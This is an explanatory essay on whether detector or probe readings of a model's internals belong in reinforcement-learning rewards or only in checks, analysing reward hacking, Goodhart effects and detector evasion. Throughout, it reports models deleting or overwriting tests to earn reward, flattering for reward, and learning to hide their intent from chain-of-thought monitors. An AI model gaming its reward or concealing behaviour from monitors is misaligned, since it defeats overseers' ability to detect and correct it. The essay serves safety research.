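# Can a verified internal property of a model serve as a training signal in reinforcement learning?

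## What is verified, and what it means to train on it

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at programming, mathematics or conversation. The score normally depends on the output alone, such as whether a program ran or a rater liked the answer. But researchers can also read some facts about a model from its intermediate arithmetic, or prove facts about its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An *internal property* is a fact of this sort, as opposed to a fact about outputs alone. Researchers disagree about whether a reading of an internal property should become part of what reinforcement learning optimises, or whether people should keep it for inspecting the model.

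A coding model that is rewarded when a faulty program passes its tests can earn the reward by fixing the program or by deleting the failing test. Deleting the test is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an environment of this kind, in which the model may rewrite both the program and the tests over up to three rounds. The post *Steering RL Training* describes a similar environment in which the model was overwriting the test function within about 100 training steps, even though the prompt included the function's name but no mention of a loophole. Reward hacking also occurs outside code, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a medical chat in which flattery earns the reward.

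Jiang and colleagues also trained a *detector*, a statistical tool that estimates from the numbers inside the model whether an attempt involves tampering. The detector gives a score from 0 to 1 and can be wrong.

When developers use the detector as a *check*, its scores don't change the model's weights. Developers run it on the model's attempts and use the results to review flagged attempts, fix the loophole, or decide against releasing the model. Once the score enters the reward, a flagged attempt gets a lower reward than it otherwise would, so unflagged attempts gain by comparison, including both honest repairs and any tampering the detector misses. Training now pushes towards low detector scores, which is close to pushing against tampering but isn't the same thing. This leaves room for *evasion*, where the tampering remains but the detector no longer reports it.

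### The parts of a training run

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes inside its layers while it processes an input. They depend on the input as well as on the weights, which change only during training.

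A *reward* is a score given to a sampled output, and training uses only the score, not how it was computed. A *loss* is a quantity that training lowers by using its gradient to work out which small change in each weight would reduce it. A detector score in the reward marks an attempt as bad, while one in the loss also provides the small change to the activations that would lower the score.

Most of the experiments on tampering update the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, usually rescaled.

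What developers would like to reward is good work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this the true reward, which nobody can compute, and distinguishes it from the proxy reward that training actually uses. In the running example the proxy is whether the visible tests pass, and the detector is an attempt to repair it. Jiang and colleagues trained on

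R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they don't, ψ (psi) is the detector's score, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the developers choose. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at one problem:

| Attempt | R | ψ | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, tests pass | 1 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Honest, tests fail | 0 | 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.1 |
| Tampering, tests pass | 1 | 0.95 | 0.525 | −0.9 |
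| Tampering, tests fail | 0 | 0.95 | −0.475 | −1.9 |
| Group average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

With no penalty, training reinforces successful tampering and an honest repair equally. At λ = 0.5, training still reinforces the tampering even though the detector has caught it with near certainty, because its reward of 0.525 is above the average of 0.25. At λ = 2, the tampering's reward falls below the average, and training now reinforces even the honest failure. Jiang and colleagues point out that, more generally, a detected shortcut can still outrank an honest failure at weights of 1 or less. No weight helps with tampering that the detector misses. If ψ is 0.05 for a successful tampering attempt, that attempt gets the same reward as the honest repair.

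Many recipes add a *KL penalty*, a term that charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, sets out the standard form. With the detector's penalty included, training maximises

E[R − λψ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over outputs sampled from the policy π, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how much drift costs. To measure the KL term, developers sample outputs from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. For a fixed reward the best policy has a closed form: take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp((R − λψ)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. A small β therefore lets the reward reshape the policy drastically,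 while a large β keeps it near where it started.

The KL penalty applies only to changes in output probabilities, so it doesn't penalize a change in activations that leaves the outputs the same. The closed form also assumes that a given output keeps its score while the policy changes. That is true if the detector runs on a *frozen copy*, an earlier version of the model that training no longer updates, but not if it reads the policy's own activations, because the same text can then produce different activations and a different ψ. The KL penalty is also becoming less common. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi's K2 and K3, all large open-weight models, don't use it.

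### Three strengths of "verified"

The word "verified" covers claims of very different strength, and a good deal of the disagreement turns on which one people have in mind.

The weakest form of verification is a correlation. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from many attempts, label each attempt as tampering or honest, and fit the classifier to tell them apart. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. One of the probes in *HACKTRACE* scores every token the model writes and averages the eight highest scores, so that a brief piece of tampering can still raise the score of a long file. The labels there came mostly from another language model, which read the final files, so "accurate" means that the probe agrees with that model on problems the probe has not seen. Even a very accurate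 probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with tampering. Jiang and colleagues guard against one version of this by comparing attempts at the same problem, which stops a probe from scoring well just by recognising the problems that are easy to cheat on. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) write in *Features as Rewards* that a probe that predicts well across contexts is evidence that the activations contain information about the concept. This doesn't show that the model uses the information.

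Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example of the gap in an interview with 80,000 Hours. His team studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Probes showed that the model still represented the request as harmful while it complied. The jailbreak had stopped that representation from leading to a refusal.

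In a causal test, researchers alter the activation that the probe reads, for instance by adding or removing the direction that represents "tampering", and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model then tampers less often, the representation plays some part in producing the tampering. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) aims for this kind of causal evidence. It uses probes to track, and to intervene on, a model's internal assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of whether the solution will score well, and its reasoning about exploits. To track these, the study shows every version of the model the same fixed solutions, so that a change in the reading reflects a change in the model rather than in the text it wrote. But a causal test covers only the inputs that researchers tried, and it shows that one route to the behaviour runs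 through the activation, while there may be other routes that training is good at finding.

A *formal verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given set. It is *sound*, meaning that whatever it certifies is true of the network as modelled, no matter how much training pressure is applied. It may still fail to prove a property that is true. The difficulty is that the property must be stated as a formula about weights and inputs, and "the model does not tamper with tests" is not such a formula. A verifier could instead prove that a probe's score stays below 0.5 for every input in the set, but this would leave open whether the probe is right about tampering. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doubts that anything else will.

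Everything else in this section concerns detectors unless it mentions proofs, because nearly all the work on large language models does.

### How often a detector is wrong

Two numbers describe a detector's errors at a given threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of real cases that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Papers often summarise this trade-off as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

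The best detector in *HACKTRACE* that needs no extra run of the language model, which combines activations with simple features of the finished files, catches 99% of shortcuts at a false positive rate of 1%. Between 16% and 22% of the attempts in the test data involved a shortcut. That is a high rate, and it flatters the detector. In *Steering RL Training* the model tampered, or tried to, in only 0.09% of attempts before training began. Here is what the same pair of error rates would mean for 100,000 attempts at roughly each of these levels:

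| | 20% of attempts tamper | 0.1% of attempts tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, flagged | 19,800 | 99 |
| Tampering, missed | 200 | 1 |
| Honest, flagged | 800 | 999 |
| Honest, not flagged | 79,200 | 98,901 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 96% | 9% |

The detector is identical in both columns. When tampering is rare, ten out of eleven flags fall on honest work.

When the detector is used as a check, its false positives are a nuisance, because people have to read about a thousand of them to find 99 real cases. If it supplies the reward instead, each false positive pushes the policy away from a legitimate way of solving the problem. Any case the detector misses earns full reward, and since training makes rewarded outputs more likely, the next batch may contain more of whatever it missed. Error rates measured before training are therefore only a starting point, because training changes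 the policy. Catching 99% of cases with a 1% false positive rate is a good result for a property with fairly clear labels. The detector that Prasad and colleagues built for invented facts found 56% of them in the trained policy's text, and 85% of its flags were correct.

### What kind of property is it?

A detector's score for tampering applies to a single attempt. The same model might tamper in one attempt and not in the next, and its activations will differ accordingly. Other properties, such as a theorem that holds for every input in a set, apply to the weights as a whole. Reinforcement learning can easily use a per-attempt score because it needs a number for each output. If a fact about the weights adds the same bonus to every attempt in a group, the bonus raises the group average by the same amount and cancels out when each attempt is compared with that average. A property of the weights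 therefore has to be added to training in another way, such as through a loss.

It also matters whether the property is internal. Whether the test file has changed is a fact about behaviour that anyone can establish by comparing two files, while whether the model represents its edit as cheating is a fact about its internals. The *HACKTRACE* detector reads activations, but its labels describe the finished files, so it uses internal evidence to estimate something visible from outside. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* objects that a probe is of little use when the hack can be checked directly. In its arithmetic experiments, the hacks that emerged under reinforcement learning were often crude and obvious, and hidden hacks, for which a probe would be most useful, almost never came up during training.

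### Where a reading can enter

The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* separates putting a probe's score in the loss from putting it in the reward. There are gentler options as well, and the full range looks like this:

- A term in the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, added λ times the probe's estimate of toxicity to the ordinary text-prediction loss. They kept the probe fixed, and the gradient ran through it into the model's weights.
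- A reward. This is R − λψ. The detector supplies a number and no gradient passes through it. Prasad and colleagues run their reward probe on a frozen copy that reads the policy's text, so the policy can change its score only by changing what it writes.
- A label on training data. In a separate experiment Wehner and Fritz sampled five answers to each prompt, marked the one with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and trained the model to favour the preferred answer.
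- A filter on training data. *Steering RL Training* tries removing flagged attempts before the update. *Drop the Act* sets the advantage of any attempt above a probe threshold to zero. A penalty pushes flagged behaviour down, whereas a filter only denies it credit.
- Selection among finished outputs. The model writes several answers and the developers keep the one that the detector scores best. No weights change, although with enough candidates the winner may well be one that the detector has misjudged.
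- A check outside training, where the reading goes to people.

The essay also mentions two practices that can accompany several of these. Developers can alter activations directly during training, for example by deleting an unwanted direction, and can retrain the detector at intervals as the policy changes.

The list runs roughly from the most direct pressure on the detector to the least. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks three of the arrangements similarly, with a gradient through the probe as the worst, a probe in the reward as better, and a probe on a frozen copy as the best of the three. That ranking rests on an argument about how training works and needs experimental confirmation.

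### Why train on internals at all

Suppose the coding model leaves the test file alone in every training attempt. Training could have removed its tendency to tamper, or the model could represent the exercise as monitored and still tamper when it represents no monitor. The files are identical in both cases, so a reward computed from them can't favor the first model over the second. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* bases its whole case on this problem. It argues that training on outputs produces outputs that score well on the examples tried, but guarantees nothing about the process behind them, and that a capable system with bad aims would also find it useful to score well. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* adds that some things may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as whether it acted a certain way only because it knew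 someone was watching.

A more mundane motive is price. Prasad and colleagues wanted to reward factual accuracy, and the reliable way to grade it was to have a large model search the web for every claim. Their probe, trained to imitate that grader, cost about a ninetieth as much per graded correction. Their employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, has a wider aim, which it calls *intentional design*. It wants to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each datapoint.

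The price argument applies to properties that someone can already grade at some expense. The argument from reasons and motives applies to properties that nobody can grade from outside the model, which makes them hard to study. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and they need some other way of detecting the property to find out whether training against the probe worked. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity, which a text classifier can recognise, and explicitly present it as a proof of concept for harder targets like deception. Tampering with tests can also be recognised without a probe. Experiments on such properties are the easiest to interpret, but the case for looking inside the model is weakest for them because they can be graded from outside.

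## The argument for using verification only as a check

The main objection to training on internals is that it teaches the model to evade detection. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

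Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned this into a rule for developers. They should train only on a model's output, never on the method the model used to produce it or on what interpretability tools reveal about that method.

### The premises

Detectors have blind spots, and a policy that has changed during training may find more of them. This argument applies to sound proofs only where the stated property differs from the one people care about.

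The next premise is that training rewards a low score regardless of why it is low, so the policy can escape the penalty either by no longer tampering or by tampering where it won't be detected. Yudkowsky says that training produces some of each but doesn't say in what proportion, which matters a lot.

Mowshowitz thinks that models in training find honesty more easily than evasion, and that they learn evasion later, under heavier pressure. He was commenting on an experiment by OpenAI, which penalised coding models whenever a second language model, the monitor, detected signs of cheating in their chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts). Early in training, the penalty produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than one trained without it. With further training, the agent learned to evade the monitor. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning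 models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent. This is evidence for the argument, but a chain of thought is text that the model samples, so the result applies to activations only by analogy.

The final premise is that developers can't tell whether training removed the tampering or hid it from the detector. A detector used in training gives a low reading in both cases. The model's outputs may not settle the question either, since developers looked inside the model largely in the hope of learning something that outputs don't show. Mowshowitz's "never" depends on this premise. Without it, the argument would show only that training on a detector works imperfectly, and developers could measure the imperfection and correct for it.

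### Goodhart's law and the test set

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Mowshowitz gives the classic example of a bounty on rat tails. Tails are a fair measure of dead rats until people are paid for them and start farming rats.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, states Goodhart's law in terms of probability. If you care about A and optimise for B because A is likely when B is true, A will often be no more likely than if you had ignored B.

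In his example, an *aligned* model is one whose aims are those its developers intended. Suppose 10% of a developer's training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Then 1,000 runs produce 100 aligned models, of which 90 pass, and 900 misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned, so a developer who discards every model that fails and starts again until one passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model.

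Suppose instead that the developer adds the test to the loss, and that a tiny change in the weights can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. MacDermott expects the chance of alignment to be about 10% again, because training will make that tiny change without changing the model's aims. He admits that this figure is an intuition about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the set-up.

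He also gives an example without AI. Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so she asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. She will probably find a French speaker. Bob uses the same test, but he lets people prepare for it by putting up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first person to walk past looks up the translation.

To avoid Bob's mistake, machine learning developers have long split their data, training on one part and holding back the rest as a *test set*. A model trained on the test questions could get them all right by memorising the answers, so its score would not show how well it would do on new questions. Those who want to use interpretability only as a check want it to serve the same purpose as a test set.

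The analogy to a test set is imperfect because a detector doesn't come with correct answers. Holding a detector back stops the policy from adapting to it, but doesn't remove the errors the detector already had. It also doesn't stop a capable model from hiding things unprompted. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that people see leaving the chain of thought alone as a panacea, even though a sufficiently smart deceptive model could avoid writing its deception down.

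### Comparing the two arrangements

A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* proposes a model that makes it possible to compare checking with training. Each training run produces one of three kinds of model:

- an aligned one, with probability p_a
- a misaligned one that the detector catches, with probability p_c
- a misaligned one that the detector misses, with probability p_u

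Take 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the values. A developer with no detector would release a misaligned model 40% of the time.

A developer who uses the detector as a check discards any model it catches and trains a new one. The first run gives an uncatchable misaligned model with probability p_u. With probability p_c the developer has to start again and faces the same odds, and so on:

p_u + p_c·p_u + p_c²·p_u + … = p_u/(1 − p_c)

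This comes to 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%, and it takes about 1.4 runs on average. Checking lowers the risk by removing bad models, without improving any individual model.

If the developer trains on the detector, no run ends in a caught model. Some of the runs that would have ended that way now produce an aligned model, and the others produce a misaligned model that the detector misses. Let f be the share that become uncatchable. If the pressure leaves the other two groups as they were, the risk is

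p_u + p_c·f = 0.1 + 0.3f

| f | Risk after training on the detector | Compared with 14.3% from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | lower |
| 5% | 11.5% | lower |
| 14.3% | 14.3% | equal |
| 30% | 19% | higher |
| 50% | 25% | higher |
| 100% | 40% | higher, and no better than having no detector |

In general, the two risks are equal when p_c·f = p_u/(1 − p_c) − p_u, which simplifies to f = p_u/(1 − p_c). The break-even f equals the risk from checking because the two arrangements differ only in what happens to a run that would have been caught. Checking replaces it with a fresh model, which ends up misaligned with probability p_u/(1 − p_c), while training replaces it with an altered model, which ends up misaligned with probability f.

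On these numbers, training on the detector is the better choice only if it genuinely fixes about six out of seven of the cases it acts on. That fraction rises as the detector improves. If the detector catches 0.39 of runs and misses 0.01, checking leaves a risk of 1.6%, and training has to fix all but about one case in 60 to match that. A detector accurate enough to be tempting as a reward also works very well as a check. However, a better detector may be harder to evade, which would lower f.

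Training can also win even though it ruins the detector. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes this point with Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after passing = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and the ratio in brackets is 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test could lower the ratio to 1, which would make passing no evidence of alignment. But if that training also made more than half of all runs aligned, the developer would still be better off than with a perfectly preserved test. According to the reply, MacDermott's assumption about tiny weight changes doesn't settle whether this would happen, because the outcome also depends on what the rest of the loss favours and on whether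 aligned models are also only a small weight change away.

I take this to be right as mathematics, but it leaves developers in an awkward position.

At f = 5%, developers who train on the detector have a safer model than checking would have given them, but the detector now passes everything, so it can't confirm this. They also can't use it to estimate f, because f counts cases the detector misses. The same is true of p_u, so developers who only check don't know the 14.3% either. Estimating f or p_u requires another source of evidence, such as models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

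### What the comparison assumes

The formula for checking treats each retry as an independent draw. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* calls this very unrealistic, since the same people make every attempt with the same data and understanding of the problem. A failure is therefore evidence that the next attempt will fail too.

Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, with equal probability. The three probabilities are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 if it's easy, and 0.3, 0.52 and 0.18 if it's hard, so their averages are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But retrying until a model passes now leaves a risk of 2.2% in the easy case and 37.5% in the hard one, or 19.8% on average instead of 14.3%. A single caught model should raise the developer's belief that alignment is hard from 50% to 87%. If f is the same in both cases, the break-even f rises to about 33%, so correlated retries make training on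 the detector a better option than before, relative to retrying. MacDermott, answering a similar comment on his own post, agreed that checking only matters where some training ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment is easy.

Retraining also has to be affordable, and the developer has to be willing to act on a bad result. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives the example of an organisation that might discard several $10 billion runs before it abandons the approach. With the original numbers, a developer who can afford only two runs, and who releases the second whatever the detector's result, faces a risk of 22%. With one run the risk is 40%, the same as with no detector.

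The comparison also assumes a fixed detector that works equally well on every retry. But a test that a half-trained model can't fake may be easy for the finished model to fake, even if nobody trained against the test. For this reason, the same post suggests rejecting models earlier in training, while they are weaker. It also argues that blind retrying wastes information, and that developers should use failures to learn which of their training ideas are bad.

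### How a check becomes an objective

Learning from failures is sensible, but it can slowly turn a check into a training signal. A developer runs the detector, finds tampering, changes the data or the environment, and trains again until the detector finds nothing. Although no gradient passes through the detector and no reward includes its score, the developer has still selected a training process because it produces a low score. Mowshowitz quotes a joke by the researcher known as davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that gradients can't enter, and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure.

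OpenAI's researchers raised the same concern about their own practice. If they only repair the loopholes their monitor finds, they may be pushing the model towards loopholes the monitor can't find. They described this pressure as very slight and had seen no empirical evidence of the effect. Mowshowitz is stricter and counts any use of the monitor's information as such pressure if it affects this model or any other.

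Taken literally, Mowshowitz's standard would count every useful check as training, because a check that never affects a decision is pointless. The selection model suggests a more practical distinction, based on what the developer does with a caught model. Starting over from scratch keeps the risk at 14.3% however many restarts it takes, provided the draws are independent. Adjusting the caught model until the detector no longer flags it makes some share f of cases uncatchable, which brings the risk back to 0.1 + 0.3f.

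The kind of repair also matters. In the coding example, a developer who makes the test file read-only stops the model from editing it in any attempt, including those the detector would have missed. If the developer instead removes only the problems on which the detector fired, the tampering it missed remains.

Using a detector only as a check involves far less selection than training on its score. Three restarts give a developer three pass-or-fail results, while a reinforcement learning run can use the detector's score on every attempt in every batch. MacDermott concedes that real validation isn't just random retrying, because developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually want the best score they can get. They can overfit to validation data this way, but he says this is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

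Small amounts of selection can add up, though. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection: over many generations, interpretability tools remove the bad behaviours they catch and further capabilities training creates new ones. Suppose each of five rounds of further training has a one-in-seven (14.3%) chance of leaving a fault that the detector misses. If nothing removes these faults, the chance of at least one after five rounds is 1 − (6/7)⁵, or 54%, even though the detector would report none.

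### Is an internal reading different from any other proxy?

Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that the rule holds internals to a standard nobody applies elsewhere. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. By convention, this is considered fine for behaviour and bad for the chain of thought, and hardly anyone tries it with internals. He sees no fundamental reason for this convention and says that whether internals should be off limits depends on empirical facts that nobody has established yet.

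This is a strong reply to the first half of the argument. The people and models that rate outputs have blind spots too, and a policy can learn to please them without doing good work. Rat tails are an example of an output that can be gamed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) adds that developers already train on such ratings, and says the resulting models seem fairly well aligned in most contexts, with exceptions such as reward hacking. John Wentworth consistently objects to both kinds of training. He thinks it's bad to train even against detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good. But his position rules out much of how developers train models today.

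The critics' answer relies on the second half of the argument. In a comment on Nanda's essay, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces, Bronson Schoen writes that the argument depends on having a held-out detector. Developers who train on behaviour can, at least in theory, still check the chain of thought to see whether the training worked. If they have trained on that as well, they can check the activations. If they train on the activations and stop seeing bad behaviour, the obvious possibility is that it persists but no longer shows in the activations, and unlike in the earlier cases, they have nothing further upstream to check.

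Nanda replies that "held-out detector" is a broad category. Interpretability is a collection of tools, and breaking one kind of probe may leave other kinds, or probes for other concepts, working. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) similarly rules out no proxy in advance, provided that measures uncorrelated with it remain available for validation. This concedes Schoen's main point, that something has to stay out of training, so the remaining disagreement is about how often different detectors fail together.

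They also disagree about who has to prove what. Schoen expects companies to assume that a useful method causes no evasion until someone shows otherwise, which he calls an inverted burden of proof. Nanda thinks evasion would be easy enough to show that he could give the project to a junior researcher. Before ruling a method out, he would also want evidence that it failed at its job and merely broke the evaluation, or that the tool it broke was important.

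Nanda also objects that interpretability may not be much of a test set. He doesn't know of a lie detector that he trusts. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and he considers those uses experimental and thinks no safety decision depends on them. If the detector isn't useful as a check, developers lose little by using it in training.

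The selection model supports this, but it also shows that they would gain little. Suppose the detector catches only 3% of runs and misses 37%. Checking reduces the risk from 40% to 38.1%, and training on the detector leaves it somewhere between 37% and 40%. Schoen worries that a company will optimise against a detector like this and reward hacking will seem to disappear, but the company will have no held-out detector that it trusts to check whether it really has. He expects the company to use the method anyway.

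## When training on a detector might leave it working

In the selection model, training on a detector is better than checking, but only if few of the cases it acts on turn into evasion. That number depends a good deal on how the detector's score reaches the weights, and the mathematics of the training update shows why.

### Two ways to lower a detector's score

Write θ (theta) for the model's weights, y for an output, and π_θ(y) for the probability that the policy gives that output. If the detector reads the policy's own activations, its score depends on the weights as well as the text, so it becomes ψ(y, θ). The expected reward is then a sum over all possible outputs:

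J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · [R(y) − λψ(y, θ)]

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest. The weights appear twice in each part of the sum, once in the probability and once in the detector's score, so the product rule gives

∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(y) · [R(y) − λψ(y, θ)] − λ Σ π_θ(y) · ∇ψ(y, θ)

Nobody can add up every possible output. But ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and with that substitution both sums become averages over outputs that the policy samples:

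∇J = E[(R − λψ) · ∇log π_θ(y)] − λ · E[∇ψ(y, θ)]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this two-part formula for any score that depends on the parameters in both ways.

The part with ∇log π is the *output term*. It makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. It uses only the score's numerical value, so it works just as well if the detector is a program with no usable gradient or a team of people inspecting activations. The part with ∇ψ is the *activation term*. It changes the weights so that the same text produces a lower score. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) describes the same split as one between influence that passes through sampling and direct influence through differentiable paths.

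Ordinary policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, use only the output term. They treat the detector's reward as a fixed number, which programmers call a stop-gradient. Putting the detector in the loss uses only the other term, because the software differentiates the detector's score on the sampled text but can't differentiate through the sampling. The two placements therefore supply different parts of the gradient, rather than different amounts of the same part. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) work through this for the KL penalty, which developers sometimes put in the reward and sometimes in the loss, in *A Comedy of Estimators*. In general, neither placement alone gives the correct gradient, but using both does, provided the samples come from the current policy.

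Suppose half of all attempts tamper, every attempt passes the tests, tampering scores 0.95, honest work scores 0.05, and λ is 2. The average reward is 0. It rises to 0.9 if the policy stops tampering, or if the policy keeps tampering but the score for tampering drops to 0.05. The full gradient pushes towards both outcomes, and progress on either one weakens the push towards the other. If tampering becomes rare first, few samples remain in which changing the activations could lower the penalty. If the score drops first, tampering earns as much as honest work, so the reward no longer pushes the policy to stop. The result depends on which change happens faster, and leaving the activation term out of the gradient makes it more likely that the policy stops tampering first.

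Leaving it out doesn't keep the activations fixed. Every update changes weights that the activations depend on, so the detector's readings can still drift, but nothing in the update pushes this drift toward a lower score for the same text.

### Reading a frozen copy

If the detector reads a frozen copy of the model with weights θ₀, as in Goodfire's hallucination experiment, the score becomes ψ(y, θ₀). For a given text, this score does not depend on θ, so ∇ψ is zero. The activation term then vanishes, and the ordinary policy gradient is the whole gradient of the expected reward.

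The policy can still evade the detector through its choice of outputs, by shifting probability towards texts that the frozen copy misjudges, as it could with any other grader. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that reward models, the networks that developers train to imitate human ratings, are already more or less probes on a network's last layer. Developers have used them for years, and the commenter sees no sign that this did anything terrible to interpretability. That is some reassurance about the policy's internals, but less about the quality of the reward, since over-optimising an imperfect reward is one of the problems that developers introduced the KL penalty to limit.

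The frozen copy also can't distinguish a policy that has lost its tendency to tamper from one that behaves only when it represents the exercise as monitored, because it receives only the text. Freezing protects the policy's internals from the reward by excluding them from the reward calculation. Developers lose little by this if a reader can recognise the property in the text, as with an invented fact, but they may lose nearly all the information they wanted about the model's reasons, which were the best argument for looking inside.

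Since training never used the policy's own activations, developers can run the same probe on the finished policy and compare its reading with the one from the frozen copy. Both readings share any errors the probe started with, so this isn't a properly held-out detector. But a large gap between them would be a sign that something had changed inside the policy that its text doesn't show.

### Properties of the weights as a whole

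A bonus for a fact about the weights cancels out in GRPO's group comparison, and the gradient shows that the problem isn't peculiar to GRPO. Call the bonus c(θ). Its contribution to the output term is

E[c(θ) · ∇log π_θ(y)] = c(θ) · Σ ∇π_θ(y) = c(θ) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Suppose the policy writes A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time, and a single adjustable parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the balance. The value of ∇log π is then 0.7 for A and −0.3 for B. A bonus of 5 raises the parameter by 3.5 whenever the policy samples A and lowers it by 1.5 whenever it samples B. The average change is 0.3 × 3.5 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 0. The expected change is zero for a bonus of any size, as long as A and B receive the same bonus.

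Schulman and colleagues explain that subtracting a constant from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. Developers therefore routinely compare each attempt's score with an average during training.

A training term that has no effect in expectation can still do harm. Shah and colleagues in effect tested this by training two models on mathematics problems with a common estimate of the KL penalty in the loss. Because the reference model is fixed, the gradient of that estimate is just ∇log π, so including it with weight β amounts to giving every output a reward of −β after the comparison with the average. The effect of this constant should average out to nothing, but because it enters after the comparison, it doesn't cancel in each update and adds noise without adding information. They tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B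 became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at every value except 0.1.

The ordinary policy gradient leaves out ∇c(θ), the direction in which the property improves. If the property has a differentiable measure, such as the margin by which a bound holds, developers can put that measure in the loss and follow its gradient. Otherwise they have to compare different models.

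*Evolution strategies* are a way to do this. Early versions, as *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) recounts, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. The version now in use on language models makes N copies of the model, adds random noise ε_n, scaled by a small number σ (sigma), to the weights of each copy, gives each copy a score, and normalises the scores to get Z_n. It then updates the original:

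θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Z_n · ε_n

where α sets the size of the step. Each copy has its own weights and therefore its own value of c, so a bonus for the property no longer cancels. The copies do have to differ, however. If the bonus is a bare pass or fail and every copy fails, the scores are equal again and the update gets nothing from the property.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that evolution strategies can train models with billions of weights, which used to look hopeless, using only 30 copies of the model per step. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to hit a target, their method raised Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, while their best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1%. Countdown is a narrow task, but *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method as competitive with reinforcement learning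 in many domains, including mathematical reasoning. None of this work rewards a verified property of the weights. The closest is *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), which trains a model so that its answer to a question agrees with its separate answer about whether it knows. The study uses evolution strategies because the score applies to the pair of answers, and so to the model that produced both.

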